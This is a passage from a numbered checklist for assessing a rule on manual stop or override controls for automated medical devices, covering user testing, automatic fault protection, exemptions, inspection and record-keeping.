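4. Does it set a limit on time, distance or dose, and require tests with real users to show that they can meet it?
5. Does it require automatic protection against faults that are too fast for a person?
6. Does it count unneeded stops as a harm, both in the maker's tests and in reports from hospitals?
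7. If it allows exemptions, does it say what evidence a maker needs and who decides?
8. Can an inspector check the override on the finished device, with the main computer disabled?
9. Does it offer small makers a standard design that counts as compliance, while leaving room for others to prove an alternative?
10. Does it require makers to record presses, failed stops and unneeded stops, and set a date for reviewing the rule against those records?
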